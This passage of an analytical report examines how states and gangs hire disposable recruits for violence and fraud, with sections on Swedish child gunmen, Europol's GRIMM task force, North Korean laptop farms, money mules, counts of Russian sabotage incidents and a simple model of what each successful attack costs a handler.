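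Sweden has also raised the maximum prison sentence for offenders under 18 from 14 years to 18, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sweden Takes Action Against Gang Crime*. The government planned to open special youth units in prisons from July 2026 to replace closed youth care, the form of detention that the girl in the Västberga case received. Parliament has allowed the police to use secret surveillance when they investigate certain serious crimes by under-15s, according to the Riksdag's *Secret and preventive coercive measures to be permitted*. Surveillance may do more than the age limit to help police catch recruiters, because the evidence against them is often on the child's phone.

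It is too early to tell whether the lower age limit works, because it has been in force for less than three months. The other changes came at nearly the same time, so a fall in shootings would be hard to attribute to any one of them. DW reports that many experts doubted the original plan, partly because gangs could recruit even younger children. In *14-year-olds can now be sentenced to prison in Sweden* (2026), the children's charity Erikshjälpen objects that the law has protected children because they understand less about the consequences of their actions.

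Recruiters already approach 13-year-olds, so the concern about younger recruits is serious. But gangs might not be able to replace every 14-year-old with someone younger, because a 12-year-old is less able to travel alone or handle an automatic weapon. Lowering the age limit might therefore still leave gangs with fewer useful recruits. It is more doubtful that it would deter 14-year-olds themselves, since the boy who killed Rio took the job even though he was old enough to go to prison.

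### Europol's task force

Europol launched a task force called GRIMM in April 2025, led by Swedish police. Its first members were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Iceland, Spain and the United Kingdom joined later. In its first year, the task force made 280 arrests and identified more than 1,400 people linked to violence as a service, according to *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests* (Blackburn, 2026).

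The arrests from the first six months, broken down in TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network*, were very uneven:

| Role | Arrests in the first six months |
|---|---|
| Instigators | 6 |
| Recruiters | 84 |
| Enablers | 40 |
| Perpetrators | 63 |

Only about 3% of those arrested were suspected instigators, perhaps because instigators are the hardest to find. In May 2026 a Swedish court gave a 21-year-old a life sentence for shooting three young people dead in a hair salon in Uppsala. Investigators believe he was a contract killer, but The Peninsula's *Sweden jails man for life for triple hair salon murder* (2026) reports that nobody has identified the person who ordered the murders.

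But one instigator can order many attacks, so there should be fewer instigators to arrest. In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a 21-year-old Swede in Sitges whom they suspect of involvement in around 20 serious violent crimes. He allegedly supplied young recruits with guns and explosives and trained them to kill, which is much more preparation than the boy who shot Rio seems to have had. Arresting one such person could prevent more violence than arresting several gunmen, unless somebody else quickly takes over.

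Four more arrests followed in September. Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026) reports that French police arrested a suspected recruiter in Paris, and Moroccan authorities arrested two Swedes and a Dane in Tangier and Agadir. One of the Swedes, also 21, allegedly had a leading role in Foxtrot and was wanted for ordering violence in Sweden and Norway. Giving orders from abroad distances a gang leader from the crimes, but he is safe only while the government there is unwilling or unable to arrest him. Morocco did not give these men the protection that Romagoza, the dance teacher accused of organising fires across the EU, has in Russia.

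### Grenades near an embassy and the evidence about Iran

Governments can also hire these gangs. On the night of 2 October 2024, two Swedes aged 16 and 18 threw two hand grenades near the Israeli embassy in Copenhagen. The grenades exploded on the terrace of a house about 100 metres from the embassy and injured nobody. The younger one admitted belonging to Foxtrot and said the gang had recruited him while he was in secondary school. Swedish prosecutors have also charged him over shots fired at Israel's embassy in Stockholm the day before.

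Two days before the grenade attack, a man handed one of the attackers 30,000 Danish kroner, about €4,000. The man, now 52, was convicted of handing over the money in September 2026, in a case about laundering 3.4 million kroner, according to B.T.'s *Mand dømt for at overlevere penge til svensker bag ambassadeangreb* (2026). Police had first suspected him of complicity in the explosions but dropped that charge, so his conviction does not show that he knew what the money was for. If the money was the fee, the attacker received at least part of it in advance, unlike those whose handlers waited for a video before paying.

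In February 2026 a Copenhagen court convicted both attackers of terrorism and attempted murder and sentenced them to 12 and 14 years. Euronews reports that they said they acted for money and had no ideological motive. The younger man's lawyer told the court that his client threw the grenades but not at the embassy, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Judges and jurors disagreed over whether the attack was terrorism. Both men have appealed, with the appeal due in autumn 2027.

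The Local (2026) reports that the court found the two had acted with unidentified people in a Swedish criminal network. The prosecutor called the network the armed wing of a "Middle Eastern terrorist organisation", but neither description names Iran.

The case for Iran's involvement rests mainly on government assessments. Sweden's security service said in May 2024 that Iran was using Swedish criminal networks to carry out violence. In March 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Foxtrot, accusing it of attacking Israeli and Jewish targets in Europe on Iran's behalf. The two governments have published little of their evidence.

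By hiring Foxtrot, Iranian officers would get recruiters, weapons and willing teenagers without having to build a network in Scandinavia. The teenagers might think they were doing another gang job. But Iran would have to accept poorly executed attacks and trust gang leaders who could tell the police who hired them.

ICCT researchers suggest that Russia may have passed some of its Scandinavian operations to Iran, which then used Foxtrot to win favour with Moscow. This hypothesis is meant to explain why they found relatively few Russian-linked attacks in Scandinavia, although its governments strongly support Ukraine. Of the 151 incidents in their data, 31 were in Poland alone.

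A low count of Russian attacks in Scandinavia is weak evidence for such an arrangement. Russia has more reason to attack Poland, which borders Ukraine and through which much of Ukraine's aid passes. Russian handlers may also find fewer suitable recruits in Scandinavia, or investigators may not yet have traced some of the attacks there to Russia. The attacks that governments attribute to Iran and Foxtrot were on Israeli and Jewish targets, which Iran had its own reasons to choose. A Foxtrot contract to burn a warehouse full of aid for Ukraine would be much better evidence that Russia was the customer.

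## Money mules and hosts of laptops for North Korean workers

People hired to receive bank transfers and send most of the money on, or to keep a stranger's laptop running at home, may not know that they are committing a crime, unlike a teenager hired to throw a grenade. Their jobs look like ordinary remote work and can last for years. They give a distant principal things that it can't get through messages alone, such as a bank account in a real person's name or a street address in Arizona.

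### What a money mule does

Money mules help criminals launder money by carrying cash or letting funds pass through their bank accounts for a commission, according to OCCRP's *Thousands Arrested in Global Crackdown on Money Mules* (2022). Much of the money comes from online fraud. Infosecurity Magazine lists fake investments, bogus holiday rentals, phishing and business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive to divert a company's payment.

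Suppose a fraudster tricks a pensioner into transferring €5,000 to a student who answered an advert for a "payments assistant". The student keeps €250 and forwards the rest. The pensioner's bank records lead the police to the student, whereas a transfer straight to the fraudster's account would have given them the fraudster's name.

Money mule recruiters use job adverts that look legitimate, social media and direct approaches. They usually target newcomers to a country, students, the unemployed and people in financial distress, OCCRP reported in 2016. People hiring saboteurs look for much the same candidates, but the job is harder to advertise because they eventually have to say that it involves a crime such as arson. A mule's recruiter can accurately describe the task as receiving payments and passing them on, and lie only about where the money comes from.

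Police commonly divide mules into three groups by what they know. Unwitting mules believe the job is real. Wilfully blind mules have noticed something is wrong and avoid finding out what. Complicit mules know the money comes from crime and move it anyway.

The middle group is the hardest to identify, because membership depends on what someone suspected and chose not to check. Under a 2011 US Supreme Court test, a wilfully blind person believes that a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. American courts can treat such a person as if they knew, but carelessness or gullibility is not enough. A mule can move from the first group to the middle one while doing the same work, for example if a friend points out that real employers don't pay their suppliers through a student's account.

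### What the counts of mules measure

Since 2016, Europol has supported the European Money Mule Action, a yearly operation against money mules. The figures below come from the European Banking Federation (2021), a partner in the operation, and its later releases *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

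| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

These numbers are a poor measure of how many mules there are. Between 2021 and 2022 the number of identified mules fell by more than half while arrests rose by more than a third. Arrests had already jumped in 2021, from the 422 that The Brussels Times' *Worldwide crackdown on money laundering ‘mules’* reported for 2020. Muling probably did not change that much from year to year. The counts depend on which countries take part, how long the operation lasts and how many suspicious accounts banks and police examine. The police worked through the autumn in 2021 and 2022, but in separate phases in June, October and November in 2023.

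Being identified as a mule also doesn't mean being convicted. Arrests equalled roughly a tenth of the number of identified mules in 2021 and 2023, and more than a quarter in 2022. Some of those not arrested may have been unwitting, or the police may have lacked the time or evidence to pursue them.

In July 2026 Spanish police announced that they had broken up a network accused of defrauding people of €140 million. SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026) reports that the network used 67 outside accomplices as mules, with at least 800 bank accounts and another 120 business accounts. These figures cover a single network, so they can't be compared with Europol's totals. If the mules held most of the 800 accounts, each had about a dozen on average, and counting people understates how much money they could move. The police made four arrests,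 in Spain, Portugal and Panama.

### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

North Korea uses similar helpers to earn wages abroad. Its government has trained thousands of programmers, many of them working from China or Russia, who take remote jobs with Western companies under false names. The United Nations estimates that they bring in up to $600 million a year, and the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) reports that the government takes 85–90% of their revenue. American sanctions ban nearly all business with the country, so no US company could knowingly hire them.

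A programmer in China can do the work remotely, but an American employer normally checks that a new employee may legally work in the United States, then posts a laptop to their home and pays wages into a bank account. The programmer therefore needs someone in the country to receive the laptop and keep it online. A home where a helper does this for several workers is called a laptop farm.

Christina Chapman hosted laptops for North Korean workers in Litchfield Park, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. According to court documents, a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn in March 2020 and asked her to be the American face of a company. She pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that ran from October 2020 to October 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*.

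Chapman was a money mule as well as a laptop host. She helped the workers pass identity checks using identities they had stolen from real Americans. When the laptops arrived, she installed software and helped the workers log in from abroad. She and the others sent false information to the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times. She also received wages into her own accounts, forged payroll cheques in the stolen names and sent money overseas.

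She shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that at one point she had so much work that she hired two assistants.

The workers got jobs at 309 US companies, including an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a major television network. They also applied to two US government agencies, mostly without success. They earned more than $17.1 million. Chapman's fees came to $176,850, about 1% of that. Over three years, she made roughly $59,000 a year, a reasonable salary for an office job.

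Chapman's operation ended in October 2023, when the FBI searched her home and took away more than 90 laptops. Each had a note giving the employer and the stolen identity that went with it. Prosecutors said that Chapman deleted about ten Skype conversations when she learned of the search. The government announced her indictment and a related arrest in May 2024 in *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme aimed at denying revenue*.

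On 24 July 2025 Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). That is longer than the seven years Roman Lavrynovych received for three fires in London, though the two countries sentence differently. Moss also ordered her to forfeit about $285,000 owed to the North Koreans and to pay a sum equal to her fees.

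Chapman told the FBI she had no idea that North Korea was involved. This may be true, since the workers had good reason to hide it and she could do her job without knowing. But 35 of her packages went to that one border city, which might have made her wonder. If she wondered and decided not to ask, she was wilfully blind about who the client was.

She must have known about the fraud, because she forged payroll cheques and her own notes recorded which stolen identity each laptop was for. Like the men at Leyton, she could not use not knowing the client as a defence, because fraud, identity theft and money laundering are crimes whoever benefits.

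### Managers, smaller farms and errands in person

Some helpers prosecuted later knew far more than Chapman says she did. Kejia Wang of New Jersey travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss a similar scheme with people overseas, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. He then became the scheme's US manager and supervised at least five hosts, according to the Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The court sentenced him together with one of those hosts, Zhenxing Wang. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that prosecutors announced charges in October 2026 against two more Americans, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo, whom they accuse of hosting laptops and helping workers use fake identity documents.

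| Case | Period | US companies | Money earned for the scheme | Helpers' pay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 2020–2023 | 309 | More than $17 million | $176,850 | 8 years 6 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | About 2021–2024 | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000, shared by six people | 9 years, and 7 years 8 months |
| Bostelle and Pena (alleged) | 2019–2026 | About 70 | More than $3 million | Not reported | Charged, no verdict yet |

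The six helpers in the New Jersey case received up to 14% of what the scheme earned, compared with Chapman's 1%. The totals may not measure quite the same thing. But a manager who has met the people overseas probably knows better what his help is worth to them and can bargain for more. His role also fits what the parcel plot suggested about trust. The principal dealt in person with one manager, who supervised the hosts, the people most exposed to a police search.

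Both Wangs pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced them in April 2026. The eight other people indicted with them in June 2025 were still at large at that time. The charges against Bostelle and Pena also name Chinese and North Korean nationals. As in the arson cases, the police mainly catch the people who live where the work happens.

The FBI says North Korean teams have started to use more laptop farms with fewer laptops in each, so that one search does less damage. Between 21 and 25 September 2026, its agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 devices, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (2026). That average of fewer than five per home fits the FBI's account, whereas Chapman had more than 90 laptops. Some of the homes were only suspected farms, so the average for real ones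 may be higher. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived.

North Korean workers now also pay Americans to attend job interviews, appear on camera in meetings, lend their professional networking accounts, give fingerprints and take urine tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes guilty pleas that include evading an employer's drug testing. Companies added some of these checks to confirm that a new employee was a real person in the right country, but each check that requires someone to be physically present creates another small job that the workers can pay someone to do.

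The FBI says North Koreans increasingly get jobs with Western companies and then hire freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country, to do the programming for a fraction of the salary. These freelancers may be doing honest work, and they are even less likely than laptop hosts to notice the fraud because nothing they handle is stolen or false.

### How a host differs from an arsonist

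A laptop host is useful to the handler every day, while an arsonist is useful only for each act he agrees to carry out. The handler can also tell at once whether the host is doing the job, without demanding a video as proof, because a worker abroad can't log in if the laptop is switched off.

The criminals, rather than the mule, bear the risk of being cheated, because the mule receives their money before passing it on. Chapman could have kept the North Korean workers' wages that reached her accounts, and the workers could hardly have sued her. A regular income gives such a helper a reason to stay honest, because stealing one month's wages would end the arrangement.

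When that isn't enough, the principal can pay another recruit in the same country to visit the host and frighten them. According to the FBI, North Korean workers have threatened Americans with violence to make them continue and have paid other helpers to go to the homes of people who run laptop farms.

A host like Chapman was cheap but not really disposable, because the workers she helped together earned an average of $5.7 million a year. If most of the seized laptops were still in use, the search may have cost North Korea several million dollars a year in wages, at least until the workers found new jobs. Splitting the laptops among many homes makes each host more disposable but, as in the parcel plot, also gives investigators more people to question.

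Hosting a single laptop can also cause serious harm. In early 2024, a host in the New Jersey scheme only had to leave a laptop on for someone overseas to use it to access the files of a California defence contractor that makes equipment powered by artificial intelligence. The stolen data included technical information under US export controls.

### Why ignorance lasts, and what ends it

Hosting laptops at home is less obviously criminal than setting a fire. Legitimate companies also send computers to people's homes, and many employees work for managers they have never met. Each payment that arrives on time makes the arrangement look more normal.

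North Korean workers also use cover stories to recruit hosts. They advertise on well-known job boards and invent companies with official-looking documents. Some say they are from China or elsewhere in East Asia and need a temporary presence in the United States. Others claim to be Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine, which gives a sympathetic host a reason to help and explains the odd request. The FBI says some workers look for people who will do what they are paid for without asking questions.

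Someone looking after 90 computers labelled with other people's names would struggle to believe that the job was normal, though someone looking after two might believe it. By making laptop farms smaller to limit what a raid can seize, the North Korean teams may also be making it easier for hosts to remain innocent, or at least to say that they were.

The people whose identities the workers steal may notice the fraud before the host does. Chapman's neighbours in Arizona would have seen little more than a lot of parcels, but the scheme left more than 70 Americans with false tax liabilities. One was refused unemployment benefit because a North Korean was working under that person's Social Security number.

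A mule is often harder to keep ignorant because a bank can see the transfers. If the bank asks where a payment came from, a mule who repeats the recruiter's explanation may still believe it, but one who invents a different story shows that he doesn't. Freezing the account is a stronger warning, since it stops the commissions and may lock up the mule's own savings. A mule who offers the recruiter a second account after that will find it hard to claim that he suspected nothing. A freeze can also preserve records for the police, who sometimes use similar records to trace payments to saboteurs.

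Laptop hosts may get no such warning, because an employer who dismisses a suspicious worker might just ask for the computer back, as at the end of any job. Chapman continued for three years until the FBI arrived, and Bostelle and Pena allegedly continued for about seven.

The FBI warns the public that these errands are illegal. The warning is sensible but overstates the law, because posting a parcel for someone is not a crime and fraud requires an intention to deceive. The FBI's notice also divides American helpers only into "witting and unwitting", with no obvious place for a host who suspected something and kept taking the money. Prosecutors have to prove what such a host knew. They had Chapman's handwritten labels as evidence, but a host with two unlabelled laptops and a plausible email from a fake company would be much harder to convict.

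## How often the method works, what it costs and where it fails

The table sets the eight cases or groups of cases side by side and follows one recruit from each.

| Case and recruit | Principal | Channel | Task | What the recruit knew | Pay promised and received | Result | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leyton fire: Dylan Earl | Wagner Group | Telegram | Get a warehouse burned | That it served Russia | £9,000 promised; €5,000 received, by his account | About £1.3 million in damage and costs | 17 years in custody |
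| Starmer fires: Roman Lavrynovych | Unknown | Telegram | Burn a car and two front doors | That it was arson, but not whose property it was | £2,000 or £3,000 promised for the car; nothing received | Car destroyed, fires at two houses | 7 years |
| "Dios" fires: Luis Murillo | GRU, according to Lithuanian police | Facebook | Photograph and burn sites near Bucharest | The task; says he did not know the client | Not reported | Photographs, but no fire | 6 years |
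| Parcel plot: Vasily Kovacs | GRU, according to prosecutors | A family friend | Drive a parcel to Vilnius | Says he did not know what was in it | None, he says | Three of four parcels burned | On trial, denies guilt |
| Ukraine: "Vlad", 17 | Russian services, according to Ukraine | Telegram | Burn a van, then bomb another | The tasks | $1,500 promised for the fire; about $100 received | One van burned; the SBU stopped the bombing | Awaiting trial when last reported |
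| Israel: Alexander Granovsky | Iranian intelligence | Telegram | Graffiti, arson, photographs | The tasks, and probably the client | Total promised unknown; thousands of dollars received | Nine cars burned | 13 years 6 months |
| Sweden: the boy who shot Rio | Unidentified client | Encrypted chat groups | Shoot someone | That it was a shooting | Not reported | Killed the wrong boy | 9 years 6 months |
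| North Korea: Christina Chapman | North Korean IT workers | LinkedIn | Host laptops and handle wages | The fraud; says she did not know the client | $176,850 received | More than $17 million earned | 8 years 6 months |

Police caught every recruit in the table, but this is weak evidence of how likely recruits are to be caught, because most public information about these cases comes from prosecutions. In seven of the eight rows, the principal got at least part of what it had ordered. The records of payment are clearest for Granovsky and Chapman, who were both useful to their handlers almost every day.

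### What the different counts include

Eight cases can't show how often the method works, so researchers have tried to count attacks. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC keep the most detailed public list of incidents linked to Russia. In February 2026 it had 151 incidents in Europe since February 2022 and profiles of 172 perpetrators. According to ICCT's *In the Media* (2026), the list includes incidents that authorities or news media have directly attributed to Russia. It doesn't require a conviction, and the incidents range from bomb plots to stickers and pigs' heads left outside mosques in Paris.

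Attribution takes time, so incident counts for the most recent months are nearly always too low. Only 12 of the 41 incidents that ICCT researchers added in the February update were from the second half of 2025 or early 2026.

A much smaller number comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It counted 34 Russian attacks in 2024, up from 12 in 2023, as Meduza (2025) reports. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* describes these as arson or serious sabotage and gives a figure of two for 2022. (CSIS itself wrote that attacks quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, which would imply three.)

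The CSIS number is smaller partly because it covers one year instead of four, and partly because the think tank counts only destructive attacks and plots. But some of its 34 attacks have nothing to do with disposable agents. According to CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, 27% of the attacks in its database involved blunt or edged instruments, including ships' anchors used to cut undersea cables, which is not work for strangers hired on Telegram. Another 15% were electronic attacks.

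These differences matter most when people try to identify a trend. In the CSIS study, Seth Jones counted only four qualifying incidents in the first half of 2025. Small Wars Journal (2025) said Western countermeasures probably explained at least part of the fall, but acknowledged that this was hard to prove. ICCT researchers have since added eight incidents from early 2025 to their own list. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London, now counts 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025, about half of them in Germany. Much of the apparent fall may have come from Jones's choice of what to count and from incidents that investigators had not yet found.

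IISS figures published in November 2026 show that sabotage rose by 16% in the 12 months to September, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks rose from seven to 14, and incidents with explosive devices from four to 11. The 14 arson attacks were 16% of all recorded incidents, which implies a total of about 90. A year earlier, seven attacks were 7% of the total, which implies about 100. Sabotage therefore increased while the total number of Russian operations fell somewhat, a distinction that Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026) also draws.

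In the same week, the risk firm Dragonfly reported that Russian-linked hybrid attacks had risen by 62% to their highest level since the start of the war (Cole, 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). The two organisations thus disagreed about whether overall Russian activity on the same continent had risen or fallen, probably because they count different things.

German security authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, more than any of the figures above, but rarely identified a perpetrator.

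| Who counted | Period | What counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to February 2026 | Incidents that authorities or media attribute to Russia, from stickers to bombs | 151 |
| CSIS | 2024 | Destructive attacks and plots, including cable cutting and electronic attacks | 34 |
| IISS | October 2025 to September 2026 | Russian-linked operations, including reconnaissance and intimidation | About 90 |
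| German authorities | 2025 | Suspected sabotage attempts in Germany | 320 |

### Who the recruits are

About 95% of the 172 perpetrators in the ICCT and GLOBSEC data had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Only one case involved serving operatives, and nine more involved people with some connection to the services. Cole reports that Russian officers carried out 64% of the incidents Dragonfly recorded before 2022, but fewer than 10% of those since 2024. Trained officers are presumably better at avoiding identification, so both sources may understate their share.

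Roughly 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, which doesn't fit the picture of a lone agent whom a handler uses once. If nobody had taken part twice and everyone with a partner had worked in a pair, 172 people could account for at most about 95 of the 151 incidents on the list. The remaining 56 or more must be repeat jobs by the same people or incidents whose perpetrators nobody has identified.

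Schuurman found that more than a third of low-level agents took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in more than one country.

About half of the perpetrators in the ICCT data did not live in the country they attacked. They came mostly from central, eastern and southern Europe, especially Moldova, Serbia and Bulgaria, did the job and left. Most were paid only a few hundred euros. Serbian police arrested 11 such travellers in September 2025, after members of the group threw paint at Jewish sites around Paris and left skeletons at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. A twelfth Serbian had reportedly trained them and is still at large. ICCT researchers argue that travellers are harder to catch. If so, their true share is probably higher than half, since the data cover only identified perpetrators.

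Forty-four of the 172 people, or 26%, had a criminal record, a smaller share than Richard Moore's complaint about unreliable criminals might suggest. Their offences ranged from petty crime to murder. The true share among recruits may be even lower, because police already hold the fingerprints or DNA of many people with a record and can match them to a crime scene, as they did with the suspect in the Leipzig airport attack. The largest group in the data is settled migrants from former Soviet countries, mostly in their thirties to fifties, which is another reason not to look only for criminals. Many of these migrants were out of work, in debt or doing manual jobs.

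Eleven of the 172, or about 6%, were under 18, while the SBU describes 26% of recruits inside Ukraine as minors. The agents Schuurman studied were typically in their mid-thirties. The difference in the share of minors may be real, since a Ukrainian teenager can set fire to something near home while many jobs in the EU require crossing a border. But it may also reflect how the SBU counts suspects.

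Payment was a motive for all but one of the perpetrators, including most of those who also sympathised with the Kremlin. A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI researchers that money was the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland. These figures may overstate the role of money, because a defendant who says he did it for money sounds less dangerous than one who says he did it for Russia.

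### Why published success rates mislead

The first ICCT and GLOBSEC report covered 110 incidents up to July 2025. According to UNITED24 Media, the report counted 89 as successful and 21 as foiled by authorities. That 81% success rate seems impossible to reconcile with Indrek Kannik's description of online recruitment as "trash fishing" with a very poor yield.

Kannik starts from the people a recruiter approaches, while the researchers start from discovered attacks and plots, so they don't count a man who ignores an advert, or who asks about the pay and then blocks the account. The network that Vot Tak followed posted millions of adverts, while the SBU suspects fewer than 1,400 people of having worked for Russia inside Ukraine. Those two numbers can't give a success rate, because the same job seekers see thousands of the adverts. Still, most failures clearly happen before anyone starts preparing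 an attack.

The 81% success rate is hard to trust, even as a measure of attacks. The list counts stickers alongside bombs, and putting up a sticker is easy, so the success rate will be high. There is also a problem with which attacks get onto the list.

The public record can understate how often attacks succeed, because failures tend to produce arrests. If police catch a recruit with a petrol can, his phone may connect him to a handler in Russia. A recruit who burns down a warehouse and gets home may never be identified, and the insurer may put the fire down to bad wiring. In a hypothetical example, recruits attempt 100 fires and 50 succeed. If investigators trace 40 of the failures but only ten of the successes to Russia, the public record will contain 50 incidents and show a success rate of 20% instead of the real 50%.

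A different bias works in the opposite direction. A fire makes the news even if nobody knows who lit it, and reporters may later link it to Russia, but nobody reports on a recruit who loses his nerve and goes home. The 81% suggests that this second bias may be the stronger one in the ICCT data, though neither can be measured.

The ICCT list could be missing many incidents. It has only 15 in Germany over four years. If Russia was behind one in ten of the 320 suspected attempts there in 2025, that would be 32 in a single year, more than twice as many. But vandals, metal thieves or domestic extremists could be responsible for a large share of the suspected attempts. The European broadcasters who checked incidents blamed on Russia found that some had other causes.

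Poland has a better record of catching people. The IISS recorded 29 Russian-linked incidents there in the year to September 2026, and 16 of them ended in arrests, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine. That 55% rate probably overstates a recruit's chance of arrest, because the authorities often need an arrest before they can blame Russia, so unsolved fires are less likely to be counted.

### What recruits earn

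Experts at a RUSI workshop in Warsaw in November 2025 described payments of a few hundred to a few thousand euros. Offers ranged from a few dollars for graffiti to $400 for installing a camera and as much as $10,000 for murder. Russian-backed Telegram channels in Britain offered £100 for a video of vandalism at a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle, according to ICCT. Believers such as Earl tend to be paid the most, often several thousand euros, perhaps because they are willing to attempt more serious attacks.

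One workshop participant said that Ukrainians are often offered only a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe get. Vitalii's $23 for burning railway equipment fits this, but the price lists that reporters saw for arson in Ukraine and in the EU were similar. The gap may be wider in actual payments than in advertised prices.

Not getting paid is common, although nobody has counted how often it happens. The 18-year-old Ukrainian convicted in Lithuania of the 2024 fire at an IKEA store in Vilnius had been promised €10,000, but RUSI reports that he received a used car instead. He still did better than Vlad, who got about a fifteenth of his fee, or Lavrynovych, who got nothing for a car he had actually destroyed. The used car may have been a cheap way for the handler to settle the debt, but somebody had to buy it and hand it over, which gave investigators another person to look for.

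Some recruits do get paid. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager recruited for reconnaissance in Poland in 2024, got about $600 in Bitcoin, but had to travel from Denmark to Poland to turn it into cash. In a case attributed to the GRU, three saboteurs received around $1,000 each from one broker's cryptocurrency wallet, which helped analysts trace the payments. These are tiny amounts for risking years in prison, but they look more attractive to someone who doesn't expect to be caught or who, like Lavrynovych, can't always afford to eat.

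### The cost of one success

A handler can tolerate a low success rate if each failure costs little enough. Suppose the handler pays a fee, w, only when a job succeeds, but spends an amount f on every recruit, for things like the recruiter's time and small trial tasks. If a share p of recruits succeeds, the handler needs on average 1/p recruits for each success, so each success costs an average of w + f/p.

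The numbers below are invented, with a fee of $3,000 and a cost of $200 per recruit.

| Share of recruits who succeed | Cost of one success if the handler pays the fee | Cost if the handler cheats the recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3,000 + $2,000 = $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 2% | $3,000 + $10,000 = $13,000 | $10,000 |

If the success rate falls to a fifth of its original level, the cost rises to only 2.6 times as much, because the handler pays no fee for failures. Even $13,000 is very little for a state that wants to burn down a warehouse. The fee promised for the Leyton fire was less than 1% of the losses it caused.

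The formula also shows when a handler gains by refusing to pay recruits. At a success rate of 10%, cheating them saves $3,000 of the $5,000. If word spreads and good recruits stay away, the handler still comes out ahead unless the success rate falls below 4%. At a success rate of 2%, most of the money goes on failures, so cheating saves a much smaller share, and a fall to about 1.5% wipes out the gain. A handler who already has trouble finding competent people therefore has more reason to pay the few who succeed.

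Yet handlers often don't pay. Perhaps word of this spreads slowly because recruits rarely know one another and can hardly complain in public about the person who ordered an arson. Warnings from police and intelligence services may do more to spread it than recruits do.

If flying recruits in and putting them in a hotel raises f to $1,000, a success costs $13,000 even when one recruit in ten succeeds. This may be one reason recruiters like people who are already nearby, despite the advantages of sending someone who will leave the country afterwards.

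The formula leaves out several factors. It treats each recruit as separate, but one arrest can bring down a whole group, as happened to the boys in Chernihiv. It also treats all successes as equal, so a burnt civilian car counts for as much as a burnt weapons factory. Some of the largest consequences fall on the Russian state instead of the handler. After the Warsaw–Lublin railway explosion, Poland closed its last Russian consulate. Estonia said in November 2026 that it would close all its border crossings with Russia after a suspected GRU plot against a drone maker, The Insider reports.

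An attack can also do more damage than the principal wanted, and a $3,000 fee is almost no guide to that risk. RUSI's *How Low-Skill Russian Sabotage Drives High-Stakes Outcomes* warns that relying on amateurs risks unintended escalation. Earl's handler complained that Earl had burned the Leyton warehouse without approval. Families lived five metres away. If people had died there, or if one of the Vilnius parcels had brought down a plane, Moscow might have faced a far harsher response than it had planned for.

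### Where attempts break down

Many attempts fail because the handler isn't there when something goes wrong, which is usually a harder problem than finding people. Aleksandr Šuranovas couldn't find a flat in Vilnius. Two men in Šiauliai ran when passers-by startled them. Petro Pochynok filmed a burning car for two seconds and fled. Someone on the spot could have told them what to do, but a handler in another country often learns of the problem only afterwards.

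How much a failure hurts the recruiter depends largely on when it happens. When the London graffiti artists dropped out because the job seemed odd, the recruiter lost only the time spent on a few messages. By the time police arrested Murillo near Bucharest, someone had already paid for his flights. The boy who killed Rio instead of his intended target did more harm to whoever hired him than if he had stayed at home. Small trial tasks make some failures happen early, when the recruiter has less to lose, but they can't show how a recruit will behave outside a guarded factory at night.

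Handlers can check the work more closely, but this requires more people. ICCT researchers report that the group behind the two attempts in Šiauliai included a Cuban whose job was to assess the damage. A video would have cost less, but someone evidently thought a recruit's own account wasn't good enough. That person still had to rely on the Cuban's account.

Russia may be getting better at the parts of these operations that require skill. The IISS identifies a growing group of semi-skilled recruits who use more complex methods. They rank between the mass of untrained people and the intelligence officers who handle the most important targets. Some of the explosive devices in its latest data had timers or remote detonators. Incidents rose from four to eleven in a year, but the numbers are so small that one busy cell could account for much of the rise. Still, a few competent people could make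 the method considerably more dangerous without raising its average success rate.

### Poor yield or useful failures

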